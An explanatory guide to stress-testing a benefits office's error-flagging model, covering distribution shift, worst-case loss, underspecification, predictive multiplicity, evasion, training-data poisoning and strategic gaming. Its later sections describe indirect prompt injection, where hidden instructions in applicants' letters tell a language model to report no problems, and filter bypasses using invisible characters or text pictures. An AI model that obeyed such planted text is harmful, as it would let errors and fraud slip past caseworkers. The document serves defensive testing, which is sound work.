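The office could run its model on applications from the last recession. In a crisis, more people apply, more of them are new to the system, and employers take longer to confirm wages. Real records show these changes together, while a tester who varies one thing at a time would miss how they combine. Suppose applications rise to 80,000 a year and the model's rates stay the same. The model would flag about 154 applications a week, but caseworkers can check only 100. After about four weeks, newly flagged applicants would wait longer than the office's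 limit of 10 working days, even though the model is as accurate as before. The stop rule would not take effect, because the office set it at 200 flags a week.

Data from past crises is imperfect for testing. Overworked staff check fewer applications during a crisis, so outcome records are often poorest for the period the tester most wants to study.

To test how the system handles missing data, the tester deletes fields. Suppose the office loses access to employment records in a week when 960 applications arrive. If the software fills the gap with zeros, reported wages appear to conflict with the records, and the model might flag 400 applications, which would trigger the stop rule. If it uses average wages instead, the model might flag only 60 applications and miss most of the errors without anyone noticing.

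Deleting fields at random is usually too weak a test, because records are more likely to be missing for particular people, such as casual workers whose employers report late. The tester should delete records in the same pattern. Corrupted values also follow patterns, such as applicants entering monthly income in a box for weekly income or swapping two digits, and a tester can copy these mistakes from real files.

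### Changes that should not alter the decision

A metamorphic test changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, often none. The office could take 2,000 applications, list each applicant's children in a different order and score them again. If 60 applications move into or out of the flagged group, whether a case is flagged would depend on the order in which the children are listed in about 1,500 cases a year.

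These tests compare the model's outputs with each other, so they don't need verified outcomes, as ISO (2025) notes in a draft standard on neural networks. This makes them less work to run, since the office's caseworkers took a long time to collect verified outcomes. The draft's examples include swapping neighbouring letters to imitate typing mistakes and adding a random web address to a social media post.

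Some changes should only move the score in one direction. For example, if an applicant's employment record shows a second job that the form leaves out, the estimated risk of an error should not fall.

A model that never flags anyone passes every test in which the decision should stay the same, so passing these tests is meaningful only if the model also has adequate recall. The tester also has to be right that the change is irrelevant to the decision. Changing the order in which an applicant's children are listed should be irrelevant, but moving the applicant to another district might legitimately change how much rent the benefit covers.

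### The worst case within a set distance

In worst-case evaluation, the tester does not name a particular change but looks for the most damaging one of limited size. Dai and colleagues describe this as a game. The institution tries to keep its losses low while an opponent, who can stand for nature, an attacker or a shift in the data, tries to raise them. As a formula,

worst-case loss = max { E*Q*[*L*] : *d*(*P*, *Q*) ≤ *r* }.

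*P* is the distribution of the test data, meaning how often each kind of application occurs in it. *Q* is any other distribution, and *d* measures the distance between the two. *L* is the loss on one application, and E*Q*[*L*] is its average under *Q*. The opponent may choose any *Q* within a distance *r* of *P*.

The simplest measure of distance is the share of applications that differ. With a radius of 5%, the opponent may replace 2,500 of the office's 50,000 applications. The model's errors now cost £1.8 million a year, at £1,200 for each missed error and £150 for each unnecessary check. The result depends on what the opponent may use as replacements. In the comparison by type of work, the false positive rates are again 7% for employees and 14% for the self-employed.

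| Replacements allowed in 5% of applications | Highest cost a year |
|---|---:|
| None | £1.80 million |
| Typical self-employed applicants in place of typical employees | £1.90 million |
| Sound applications that the model wrongly flags | £2.18 million |
| Applications of any kind | £4.80 million |

In the last row, the opponent replaces 2,500 correctly handled applications with 2,500 errors that the model misses. The office has seen nothing to suggest that this could happen, and Cheng and colleagues warn against letting a stress test become an arbitrary worst case. But if the tester allows only changes in the mix of employees and self-employed people, the model looks safe against nearly everything, because the test excludes most of what could go wrong.

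Other distances involve the same kind of judgement. The Wasserstein distance, which Cheng and colleagues use, measures the minimum distance cases would have to move to turn one dataset into the other, so someone has to decide how far apart two applications are. A population five years older is close to the original data if one year of age counts as much as £10 of monthly income, but if a year counts as much as £1,000, it may lie outside the radius and the tester never considers it.

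The office can base the radius on how much its applications have changed from year to year. If the self-employed share usually moves by 2 percentage points but moved by 8 in the last recession, the office has to decide whether the test should cover another recession. Ideally, it should calculate the worst-case loss for several radii and report the smallest radius at which the system fails a criterion. It should report the distance measure and radius with each worst-case figure, because a reviewer can hardly interpret the figure without them.

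### Whether the old decision is still close to the best

Data can change a great deal without giving the office any reason to act. If more people apply by phone, a statistical test will detect the difference, but the best threshold may stay where it was. Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026), in *Deciding When to Decide*, therefore test whether the existing decision is still nearly as good as the best available one. They measure

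gap = average cost of the old decision on new data − average cost of the best decision on new data.

When the base rate falls to 2%, keeping the old threshold costs the office about £1.21 million a year. If a higher threshold flagged only 2,000 applications and caught 350 errors, the 650 missed errors and 1,650 unnecessary checks would cost about £1.03 million. If that is the best threshold, keeping the old one costs £185,000, or 18%, more than switching to it. An office that tolerates an extra cost of up to 10% should change the threshold.

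The benefits office has written down how serious each error is, but many institutions have not. For those institutions, Zheng and colleagues first work out which priorities would have made the original decision the best one at the time. They use half of the new data to find a better decision under those priorities, and the other half to compare it with the original. Using the same data for both steps would make the new decision look better than it is. They raise an alarm only if the gap exceeds the tolerance by more than chance would explain.

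In one experiment, a shop had to divide its space among clothing, shoes and accessories, with pictures of these items representing customer demand. Zheng and colleagues first changed which garments appeared without changing the demand for each group. In the strongest such shift, tests that look for any change in the data raised an alarm in all 50 trials, while the new method did so in 6%. They then shifted demand so that the old division was no longer the best, although its cost barely changed. The new method detected the strongest version of this shift 68% of the time, compared with 4% for a test that tracked cost. At a third of that strength, the new method's detection rate fell to 14%.

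They also tried the method on a plan that grouped Atlanta's 78 police beats into six zones. The plan took effect in December 2011, and the police replaced it in March 2019, citing uneven workloads and response times. A test for any change in the data gave an alarm at every check, while the new method gave its first alarm in June 2016. The variance in workload between zones then rose by about 18% in 2017, according to an earlier study by Zhu and two other researchers. The replacement plan reduced the workload imbalance by 43%, so a much better plan existed. But this evidence comes from one city, and the researchers knew the outcome when they did the analysis.

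The method assumes that the cost formula is correct. If it gives no alarm, the decision may be adequate, or there may be too little data or too little clarity about the institution's priorities to tell. Zheng and colleagues designed the method for decisions already in use, but the office could run it on simulated shifts before release to learn which ones would require a new threshold.

### Equally accurate models that behave differently

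Training usually begins from random numbers. If a developer changes the random seed, the value that fixes those numbers, the same program and data will produce a slightly different model. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that perform equally well on held-out data. These models may behave very differently under new conditions, and testing them on held-out data gives the developer no way to choose between them.

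With underspecification, a sound model can score just as well as a faulty one, and the developer gets one or the other by chance. A fault in the data can instead make the faulty model score better. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer model that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink predicted the diagnosis in the training pictures, so any model that used it would score better on similar pictures.

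D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They started with five basic models that differed only in their random seed, then adapted each to the task 20 times. On the main test, all 100 versions scored between 83.4% and 84.4%. The researchers then made the task harder with spelling mistakes, meaningless additions such as "and true is true", and sentences in which shared words were a misleading clue. On most of these stress tests, the versions' scores varied far more than on the main test.

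A version's rank on the main test was also a poor predictor of its rank on the stress tests. The correlation was 0.07 for the misleading-clue test and about 0.4 for the spelling-mistake test. Results on different stress tests were mostly weakly related too, so a version that did well on one could easily fail on another.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury, all with similar scores. They then altered the recorded times of laboratory tests, which partly reflect hospital routine rather than illness. They found signs of underspecification in this and every other application they studied. Their evidence comes from models from 2020 or earlier, so the size of the differences may not carry over to newer systems.

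A stress test result therefore applies only to the trained model that was tested. If the office retrains its model, even with the same program and data, it has to repeat the stress tests. It should also train several versions before choosing one. Ten versions might all have a recall close to 50% on last year's applications but range from 34% to 47% on the new form. The office's criteria allow a loss of 10 percentage points, so some versions would pass and others would fail. The office can pick the version that did best, but it should confirm the result on fresh applications, because the best of ten scores is partly due to luck.

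### People whose result depends on the choice of model

Two models can have the same recall and precision and still flag different people. Suppose two such models each flag 5,000 applicants, with 3,500 in common. Whichever model the office picks, 1,500 applicants, or 30% of those flagged, are checked only because of that choice. If the office switched models, 3,000 applicants would be treated differently.

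Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, define two measures of this effect. They start with the most accurate model they can find, *h*₀, and consider every competing model *h* whose error rate is within a chosen margin of it. For *n* people with records *x*₁ to *xₙ*,

ambiguity = (1/*n*) Σ*ᵢ* max*ₕ* 1[*h*(*xᵢ*) ≠ *h*₀(*xᵢ*)]

discrepancy = max*ₕ* (1/*n*) Σ*ᵢ* 1[*h*(*xᵢ*) ≠ *h*₀(*xᵢ*)].

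The bracket equals 1 if the two models disagree about a person and 0 if they agree. Ambiguity is the share of people about whom at least one competing model disagrees with the chosen one. Discrepancy is the largest share of people whose results could change if the institution switched to one competing model. If the office's two models were the only candidates, both measures would be 6% (3,000 of 50,000). With more candidates, ambiguity can keep rising even if no single switch affects many people.

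Marx and colleagues tested simple linear models on eight sets of American criminal justice data, most of them used to predict whether someone would be arrested again. They measured ambiguity, the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one competing model with accuracy within one percentage point of the best model's. Ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53% across the datasets. In data from COMPAS, a commercial tool for assessing defendants, it was 44%, and switching to a single competing model could change the prediction for 17% of people. In a related dataset on violent crime, ambiguity was 72.9% for African-Americans and 37.2% for white people.

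These models were wrong about a third of the time, so they could disagree about many people. Two models that are both right about a person must agree, so discrepancy can't exceed twice the best model's error rate plus the margin. The office's model is wrong about 10% of applications, and with a one-point margin the limit is 21%. Such figures can look small because most applications pass under any model, so the office should also report the share of flagged applicants whose flag depends on which model is chosen.

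Checking only some of the possible models will probably understate the problem. When Marx and colleagues compared 1,100 models from a standard program, they found an ambiguity of 10% in the COMPAS data, compared with 44% when they searched all linear models. A tester can use a limited set of models to show that the problem exists, but not to rule it out.

For systems that output probabilities, *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) counts the people whose estimated risk changes by at least a chosen amount. A change from 9% to 12% matters at the office because it crosses the office's break-even point of 11%.

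How the office should handle contested cases depends on how many serious errors they contain. Suppose the 3,500 shared flags include 850 serious errors and each model's own 1,500 flags include another 150. Precision is then 24% for the shared flags and 10% for the contested ones. Since 10% is below the break-even point, checking the contested applications costs slightly more than it saves. But if the office dropped them all, recall would fall to 42.5%, below its minimum. The office could instead average the scores of many models, then repeat the test with a new batch to see whether the list of flagged applicants has become more stable.

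Marx and colleagues suggest other responses, such as giving people with conflicting predictions the more favourable result. They also considered choosing the fairest of the competing models, but in the COMPAS data 102 of them were nearly equal on the fairness measure, so this did not identify a single model to use.

Chance also affects human decisions, since an applicant's result may depend on which caseworker opens the file. To judge whether the model is more arbitrary, the office can give the same applications to two caseworkers and compare their disagreement rate with the models'. The effects can differ even if the rates are equal, because an applicant who gets a strict caseworker this year may get a lenient one next year, while a fixed model will probably flag the same applicant each time.

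### How staff label the training cases

Another modelling choice is how to word the question for the people who label training cases. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that people label the same material differently when asked about a fact than when asked whether it breaks a rule. For a dress code, some people labelled whether photographs showed features such as a short skirt, while others read the code and judged whether the outfit broke it.

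Scientific American's *Algorithms Are Making Important Decisions. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* reports that models trained on factual descriptions flagged more violations among outfits and school meals than models trained on people's judgements. The researchers suggest that people take more care when a mistake could harm someone.

The benefits office could ask caseworkers either whether reported income differs from the employment record, or whether the application contains an error that would lead to a substantially wrong payment. Many small differences have an innocent explanation, such as a late payslip, so the first, factual question will probably produce more "error" labels. The office can measure the effect of the wording by having separate groups of caseworkers label the same applications under each version, training one model on each set of labels, and comparing which applications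 the models flag.

The more lenient labels may not be right, because caseworkers may excuse errors that the law counts as serious, or excuse them more readily for some applicants than for others. The office needs to use the question that matches the decision it will make, and use the same question to label the test cases.

### Repeated runs and rewordings for language models

A language model can give different answers to the same question because it usually picks each word partly at random. Dai and colleagues argue that this randomness makes such models hard to certify for critical uses, since a plausible answer can still break a rule that allows no exceptions. A tester who runs each case only once can't tell whether the model would give the same answer again.

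Suppose the office uses a language model to read applicants' letters and report whether they mention a job missing from the form. The tester runs 500 letters five times each with identical instructions, and the answer changes for 30 of them. The tester then rewords the instructions in four ways without changing their meaning and runs each letter once with each of the five versions. This time the answer changes for 75 letters. Random variation probably accounts for about 30 of these, and the wording for most of the rest.

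Many systems let the developer turn off most of the randomness. The answers then repeat more reliably, but they can still depend on arbitrary choices in how the instructions are worded. If the office tested the system only by repeating the same instructions, it would conclude that the system was stable and miss the 45 or so letters for which the wording matters.

The tester should also reword the letters, because applicants describe the same facts in different ways. "I help out at my brother's shop on Saturdays and he pays me" and "I have a part-time job in retail" should lead to the same answer. The tester should pay particular attention to poor spelling and translated phrases, since a system that misreads them will make more mistakes about people who are not writing in their first language.

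Some changes of wording alter the meaning of a question. In the American grants case, officials asked whether projects related "at all" to diversity. Replacing "at all" with "mainly" would set a different criterion, so different answers would be correct. Someone who knows the policy has to confirm that the test versions mean the same thing.

### When fairness corrections fail

Developers often adjust a model to treat groups more equally, for example by dropping an applicant's sex from the inputs or setting a different threshold for each group. Monjezi and colleagues built a tool that searches for plausible variations of the data under which such an adjustment stops working.

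The tool works in four steps:

1. It infers from the data which variables might influence which others. Often the data can't settle the direction. In American census records, for example, an arrow between sex and occupation could point either way.
2. It builds a model for each possible set of directions and uses it to generate new datasets. It rejects generated people who are too unlike those in the original data.
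3. It applies the adjustment to pairs of these datasets and measures the gap between groups in the share of deserving people who get a favourable result.
4. If the adjustment narrows the gap in one dataset and widens it in the other, the tool reports a failure. Otherwise it alters the most promising versions and continues until time runs out.

Dropping sex from the inputs narrowed the gap by 13 percentage points in one version of the census data and widened it by 9 in another that was equally consistent with the original records. Monjezi and colleagues also tested two well-known methods that adjust a finished model's decisions, each on 15 combinations of dataset and training method. One held up in five of the 15 and the other in two. When they tested the choice of inputs on the original datasets alone, the results varied much less, so a tester without the generated versions would have thought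 the practices more reliable.

If this search finds a failure, the correction can fail on a plausible dataset, but the institution may never encounter such data. The tool also assumes that no unrecorded factor influences several variables at once, which is doubtful for people's incomes and jobs. It is most useful for finding corrections that need closer study.

Before the benefits office raises the threshold for self-employed applicants to spare them unnecessary checks, it should test the new threshold on data in which the links between self-employment, irregular earnings and errors are slightly different.

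### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

The ISO/IEC 24029 standards deal with the robustness of neural networks, the type of model behind most modern language and image systems. Part 2, from 2023, covers formal methods, which can prove that no change within a defined range alters a result. Such a proof might show that no change of less than £5 in reported rent would flip the decision on a particular application. Part 3 covers statistical methods, which give no such guarantee but let testers explore a much wider range of conditions. ISO released a draft of Part 3 for comment in December 2025.

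The draft distinguishes robustness within the intended area of use from robustness outside it. For a speech recognition system designed for the German spoken in Germany, background noise is within that area, while Austrian German is outside it. A change in the proportions of different speakers can also fall outside it. If the developers expected equal numbers of men and women but 80% of the speakers are men, overall performance may change even though each voice is of a kind they expected.

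Under the draft, an organisation has to describe the intended use and the expected disturbances, then set and justify a limit for each test before running it. Testers have to examine disturbances separately where possible and also in meaningful combinations. At the benefits office, for example, a new form and missing employment records might each reduce recall by 6 percentage points, within their limits of 10, but together reduce it by 18.

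ISO also advises retesting a model when engineers move it to different hardware or software, because small differences in arithmetic can change its results. An application that scores just above the threshold in the laboratory might score just below it on the office's computers.

The draft, like the three procedures from 2025, leaves each organisation to set its own limits. It covers only neural networks, but an office with a simpler model can follow most of the same steps.

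### The objection that testers can only vary what they have thought of

All the tests described so far depend in some way on someone predicting what might change, and a critic could reasonably argue that the most damaging changes are those nobody predicts. A benefits office that listed its test conditions in 2019, for example, would probably have left out a pandemic.

Search methods reduce this problem without removing it. A worst-case calculation can uncover a harmful mixture of applicants that no one had described, and the tool built by Monjezi and colleagues can find unexpected combinations of causes. But both use only information already in the data, so neither can generate a new type of employment that the form has no box for.

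ISO recommends that testers first break the intended use down into conditions, then collect failures from real operation and add the kinds of disturbance they had missed. Before release, the office has no failures of its own model to study, but it has complaints, appeals and caseworkers' memories of past disruptions. Other offices may have records of failures in similar systems.

The office can also test its list of likely changes by giving a colleague only the information available five years ago, asking them to list likely changes, and comparing the colleague's list with what happened. If the colleague missed two of the five changes that affected applications most, the current list probably has similar gaps.

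Testing can miss a failure even in a situation that everyone would think to test. Dai and colleagues cite a December 2025 recall of Waymo's driverless cars over a software fault that could make them pass stopped school buses.

For changes that are not on the list, the office can have the system send unfamiliar applications to a caseworker instead of scoring them. To test how reliably it does this, the developer can remove all applications from one group, such as foster carers, from the training data and retrain the model. The tester then submits 300 of the removed applications. If the system sends 240 to a caseworker, it has scored the other 60 with no applications from foster carers in its training data, and caseworkers should check how many of those 60 scores were wrong.

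## Testing against people who try to manipulate the system

Someone who wants to avoid being flagged will look for the change that the model handles worst, whereas a recession changes applications without anyone intending to fool the model. A weakness that rarely matters when changes happen by chance can therefore decide the result every time someone exploits it. To test for this, the tester describes who might try to manipulate the system, then tries to manipulate it as that person would.

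### Describing the adversary

For each of the three attackers that the benefits office has identified, the tester records an aim, knowledge of the model, the fields the attacker can change, the cost of a change and the number of attempts:

| | Applicant acting alone | Organised group | Dishonest caseworker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Avoid a check | Get many false applications paid | Protect certain applicants |
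| Knowledge | Guesswork and hearsay | Results of earlier applications | Records and checking procedure |
| Can change | Self-declared answers | Self-declared answers and some documents | Recorded outcomes of past checks |
| Cost | Risk of a penalty | A new identity for each attempt | Risk of dismissal and prosecution |
| Attempts | One or two a year | Hundreds | Many, over months |

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attackers by how much they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its training data and defences, while a black-box attacker sees only what an ordinary user sees. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, for example of which fields the model uses but not how it weighs them. Few people will have white-box knowledge of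 the office's model, but a test that assumes it shows how much damage a leak could do.

Keeping the model secret gives limited protection. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods can fool a model that reveals only its results, typically in fewer than 1,000 tries. A person who applies once a year will never make that many, but a group with hundreds of false identities might come close. The office will notice a run of nearly identical applications only if it keeps suitable records. *Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle* (Galinkin, 2022) recommends asking during design whether staff log the model's inputs well enough to trace bad behaviour, and which actions follow automatically from its output.

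Testers should try simple methods before sophisticated ones, because real attackers often do. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face checks that American states used for unemployment benefits. People wore masks, or submitted deepfakes or pictures of other people. Vassilev and colleagues also describe a study of 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector was unsure about. Attackers had altered 100 of them to fool the detector, using simple methods such as cropping or blurring images.

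An attacker who can log in and delete a flag does not need to fool the model. Tjoa, Buttinger and colleagues therefore propose combining attacks on the model with a risk analysis and ordinary penetration testing, in which testers try to break into the surrounding computer system.

### Poisoning the training data

Evasion affects only the altered application, but poisoning can affect applications the attacker never touches. The office is exposed to poisoning if it retrains its model on caseworkers' recorded decisions.

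Crude poisoning lowers performance for everyone, and staff will usually notice the fall in recall or precision. Poisoning aimed at a small group is much harder to detect. Suppose 50 past applications share an unusual combination of answers, and 10 of them contained serious errors, a rate of 20%. If a group submits 200 truthful applications with the same combination, the rate drops to 4%, the office's average, and a retrained model may stop flagging such applications. Overall recall would fall by at most half a percentage point. Rechecking the labels would not expose the attack, because caseworkers would have labelled all 200 applications correctly.

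The tester can add such records to a copy of the training data, retrain the model and measure recall in the affected group. Repeating this with 20, 50 and 100 records shows how many an attacker would need.

Developers can remove training records that look different from the rest, or any record that makes the model less accurate. But Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning notoriously hard to defend against, and they recommend controlling access to training data and tracking where each record came from. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) suggest attaching a digital signature to each record and its label, which exposes any later alteration. A signature can't expose a false label that a dishonest caseworker originally entered, so the office also needs a second caseworker to recheck a random sample.

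### Lawful adaptation to a known rule

People can also change their records without lying or breaking any rule. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a hypothetical school that considers how many books an applicant's parents own, because the number correlates with success at school. Parents who know this can buy books they never read to improve their child's chances of admission.

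Hardt and colleagues treat the problem as a game. The institution publishes a rule *f*, which gives each possible record a value of 1 (accept) or −1 (reject). A person with record *x* can switch to another record *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*), and chooses

Δ(*x*) = the *y* that maximises *f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*).

Moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so people change their record only if they can reach an accepted one for less than 2. The institution wants *f*(Δ(*x*)) to match the right decision for the original record *x* as often as possible.

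Suppose the school wants students whose families own at least 200 books. A book costs £5, and a place is worth £502 to every family. If the school publishes a requirement of 200, any family with 100 or more can buy enough books to qualify. If it publishes 300, families with at least 200 books will buy the rest for £500 or less, while a family with 199 won't, because it would have to spend £505. The school then admits the students it wanted, except that a family with 250 books loses its place if it can't afford 50 more or thinks buying them is dishonest.

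For costs of this simple kind, Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to compute a nearly optimal rule. They also proved that, for costs in general, even getting close to the best rule is computationally intractable. In an experiment with spam from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard one even when spammers did little gaming and the cost estimates were only roughly right. Most later methods assume that the model adds up weighted fields. *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* (Geary, Gao and Gouk, 2025) shows how to calculate people's best responses to more complex models, which testers could use in an evaluation.

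Some adaptation is welcome. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models people who can either manipulate their record or genuinely improve. They prefer to improve when that takes little effort and to manipulate when it takes too much. An applicant who hears that a mismatch in income triggers a check may look up their payslips and enter the right figure, which removes both the flag and the error. Another may learn that irregular earnings raise the score and ask their employer for equal monthly pay. That is lawful, but if the application also misstates their rent, it is no longer flagged even though it still contains that error.

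The office can give welfare advisers a description of the model, ask what they would tell clients to do, and then score applications with those changes made. It should assume that applicants know the rule. As Hardt and colleagues point out, information leaks, and outsiders can often work out a rule from its results.

### Why attacks on images do not transfer to forms

Much of the research on evasion concerns images, in which an attacker can slightly alter thousands of pixels without anyone noticing. But a benefits application may have only a few dozen fields. Many hold categories such as "employed" or "self-employed", with nothing in between. Other fields depend on each other, as total income depends on wages and pensions. Some come from official records that the applicant can't alter, and the software may calculate further inputs that the applicant never sees.

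An attack designed for image models, when applied to an application form, might find that an applicant can avoid a flag by reporting 2.3 children. The software would reject that answer, so the tester would record a failed attack and might conclude that the model is safe. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), a benchmark for attacks on models that use tables of data, found that testers overestimate robustness when they ignore the links between fields.

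For a test to be valid, the tester must first list which fields in a record are fixed, which values each of the others allows, and how the fields depend on each other. Every altered record must obey these rules. Simonetto and colleagues combine two search methods. One uses the model's calculations to move a record towards the wrong decision, and corrects the record when it breaks a rule. The other generates many altered records, keeps those that fool the model with small, valid changes, and recombines them.

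A record can satisfy every automatic rule and still look absurd to a person, so caseworkers should read a sample of the successful attacks and discard any they would have stopped.

### Results on tabular decision models

Simonetto and colleagues tested over 200 neural networks on five datasets, covering loans, phishing addresses, survival in intensive care, malware and traffic from hijacked computers. They attacked only cases an attacker would want to disguise, such as loans that borrowers failed to repay, so their accuracy figures are in effect recall, the share of such cases that a model correctly identifies.

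They also tried adversarial training, in which the developer adds attacked records with their correct labels to the training data. These are the results for loans:

| Model design | Ordinary training, no attack | Ordinary training, under attack | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, under attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 7.9% | 73.9% | 70.3% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 0.0% | 69.5% | 63.0% |
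| VIME | 67.0% | 2.4% | 65.5% | 10.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 53.6% | 15.6% | 12.1% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With ordinary training, the five designs were within about three percentage points of each other before the attack but ranged from 0% to 54% after it. A lender that tested only on past loans would have had no reason to prefer STG. Adversarial training greatly improved two designs, barely helped one and made the other two much worse.

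Other datasets gave different results. Ordinary models caught 92% to 94% of phishing addresses before the attack and 9% to 58% under it. On malware, no model lost more than two percentage points. A lender therefore can't assume that a design is safe because it resisted attacks on another task.

A defence that improves recall under attack can also raise the false positive rate. Adversarial training raised TabTransformer's recall under attack from 8% to 70%, but the published precision and recall imply that its false positive rate rose from about 38% to 45%. For phishing addresses, the TabNet model with adversarial training had the best recall under attack, at 92%, but it did so by flagging about 59% of legitimate addresses, compared with about 5% before the defence. The benefits office should therefore apply its 10% limit on false positives to any defended model.

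These attacks made only small changes, as measured by a standard mathematical distance. That distance does not reflect how hard a change is for a person to make. An applicant can type a false income in seconds, but may need forged documents to claim a false employer. The loan data cover only loans the lender approved. All the attacked models were neural networks, although many institutions use other kinds of model for tabular data.

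### The benefits office under attack

For each of the 1,000 serious errors that the office's model catches, the tester looks for a valid change to the applicant's own answers that would avoid a flag. Suppose 600 would go unflagged if the applicant changed one answer, the number of hours worked each week. With the threshold unchanged, the model would then catch 400 of the 2,000 serious errors, so recall under attack is 20%, below the 40% minimum set by the office's limit on losses under stress.

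Recall falls to 20% only if everyone who can escape detection does so. Many of these applicants made an honest mistake and have no reason to hide it. Recall stays at 40% or above if no more than 200 of the 600 alter their hours. The office can't know before release how many will, so it should report the range from 20% to 50% and the point at which the system fails.

The office could retrain the model on altered applications. Or it could leave the model alone and have software compare the stated hours with employers' payroll reports, which exist for 480 of the 600. The results might be:

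| | Recall without an attack | Recall if everyone who can escape does |
|---|---:|---:|
| Present model | 50% | 20% |
| Retrained model | 46% | 31% |
| Present model with hours verified | 50% | 44% |

If the comparison costs £100,000 a year and each missed error costs £1,200, it pays for itself once it prevents 84 escapes. It would prevent that many if about 105 of the 600 tried to escape. Verification also leaves the flags on everyone else unchanged, while retraining could move unnecessary checks on to different people.

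The tester then has to attack the improved system, because applicants will move on to the next-easiest answer to manipulate. Some might claim to be self-employed, since self-employed people have no payroll reports. If 250 of the 880 cases now protected could escape that way, recall under attack would fall to 31.5%, and the office would also need to verify new claims of self-employment. Published defences often fail at this stage. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which researchers defeated 13 of them by tailoring attacks to each one.

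### What a proof of robustness guarantees

If an attack test finds nothing, a better search might still succeed. A proof rules out every attack of a stated kind. Formal verification can provide one but is hard to apply to large models. Randomized smoothing can handle larger models, in three steps:

1. Make many copies of a record and add random noise to the numbers in each.
2. Run the model on every copy.
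3. Return the most common decision.

The resulting decision stays the same for any change to the original record smaller than the certified radius,

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The noise is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. p_A is the probability that the model returns the most common decision on a noisy copy, and p_B is the probability of the next most common. Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. Because the tester estimates both probabilities from a limited number of copies, they must use a lower bound for p_A and an upper bound for p_B. The guarantee then holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%.

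Suppose the office adds noise with a σ of £20 to weekly income and weekly rent, and the model flags an application in 90% of the noisy copies. With 0.9 and 0.1 as the cautious values, the radius is 10 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about £25.60, so a £20 change to income alone can't remove the flag. But the formula measures the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each field. Changing both income and rent by £20 therefore counts as a change of about £28.30, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

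The guarantee also does not cover a switch from "employed" to "self-employed", a missing document, or an income figure that is £100 too low. It applies only to the smoothed system, so an office that runs the original model without the noise has no guarantee. More noise can extend the radius but also hides useful information, which tends to make the decisions less accurate. A proof that a decision will not change also does not show that the decision is right.

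Similar proofs exist for poisoning. A developer can split the training data into 50 separate parts, train a model on each and take a majority vote. If 35 models vote to flag an application and 15 vote to pass it, an attacker has to change 10 votes to produce a tie. Each poisoned record is in only one part and can change only one vote, so nine poisoned records can't alter the result. But splitting a year of the office's applications 50 ways leaves only about 40 serious errors in each part, which may be too few to train a useful model.

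### Instructions hidden in documents

If the office uses a language model to read applicants' letters, the model receives the office's instructions and the letter together as text, and it can mistake words in the letter for instructions. An applicant could add a sentence telling the model to report no problems, and could format it so that a caseworker would not see it. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection and list it among the ways to cause wrong results, expose private information or stop a system from working.

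The tool in the earlier example reports whether a letter mentions a job missing from the form. Suppose the tester takes 200 letters that do mention one, and the tool reports 180 of them. Adding a hidden instruction to each letter reduces that to 150, while adding a harmless hidden sentence of the same length reduces it only to 176. The instruction itself therefore accounts for about 26 lost reports, or 14% of the original 180.

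An attacker can try many wordings and needs only one that works. If each has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 40%. The tester should report the average success rate and the rate for the most successful wording, after confirming the latter on letters that weren't used to select it. A success rate published for another tool can't replace this test, because the result depends on the model, the office's instructions and the kind of document.

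Searching letters for suspicious phrases is a weak defence. Vassilev and colleagues describe chatbots that blocked a forbidden term in plain English but gave harmful information when the same term appeared as a picture made of typed characters. Galinkin mentions attacks that use invisible characters to get past text filters.

A stronger measure is to turn each page into an image, read the text back from it and compare the result with the text in the original file. If the two differ, the letter goes to a caseworker. A visible instruction would pass this check, so the tester should include visible instructions too. The office can further limit the damage by restricting the tool to a fixed set of answers and not letting it clear applications.

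### Whether to secure the process first

Raff and colleagues argue in a paper for AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society, that most companies do not yet need robust models. They write that training a robust model can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing and usually makes it less accurate on ordinary cases. Changes to the surrounding process often reduce the risk at lower cost.

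They support this with a simple model of costs. Let *A* be the accuracy of the ordinary model, *z* the accuracy lost by making it robust, and *p* the share of cases that are attacks. An ordinary error costs *c*ₙ and a successful attack costs *c*ₐ. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust one makes no more errors on attacks than on other cases. Leaving out the cost of training, the two models are equally good when

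*z* = *c*ₐ*pA* / (*c*ₙ(1 − *p*) + *c*ₐ*p*).

Raff and colleagues give an example in which the ordinary model is 95% accurate, 1% of cases are attacks, and an attack costs as much as an ordinary error. The robust model is then worthwhile only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. If an attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the acceptable loss rises to 8.7 points, and at a hundred times as much, it rises to nearly 48. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a fraudulent borrower moves the money abroad. The formula therefore gives no general reason to avoid robust models, and an institution needs its own estimates of how common attacks are (*p*) and how much they cost (*c*ₐ).

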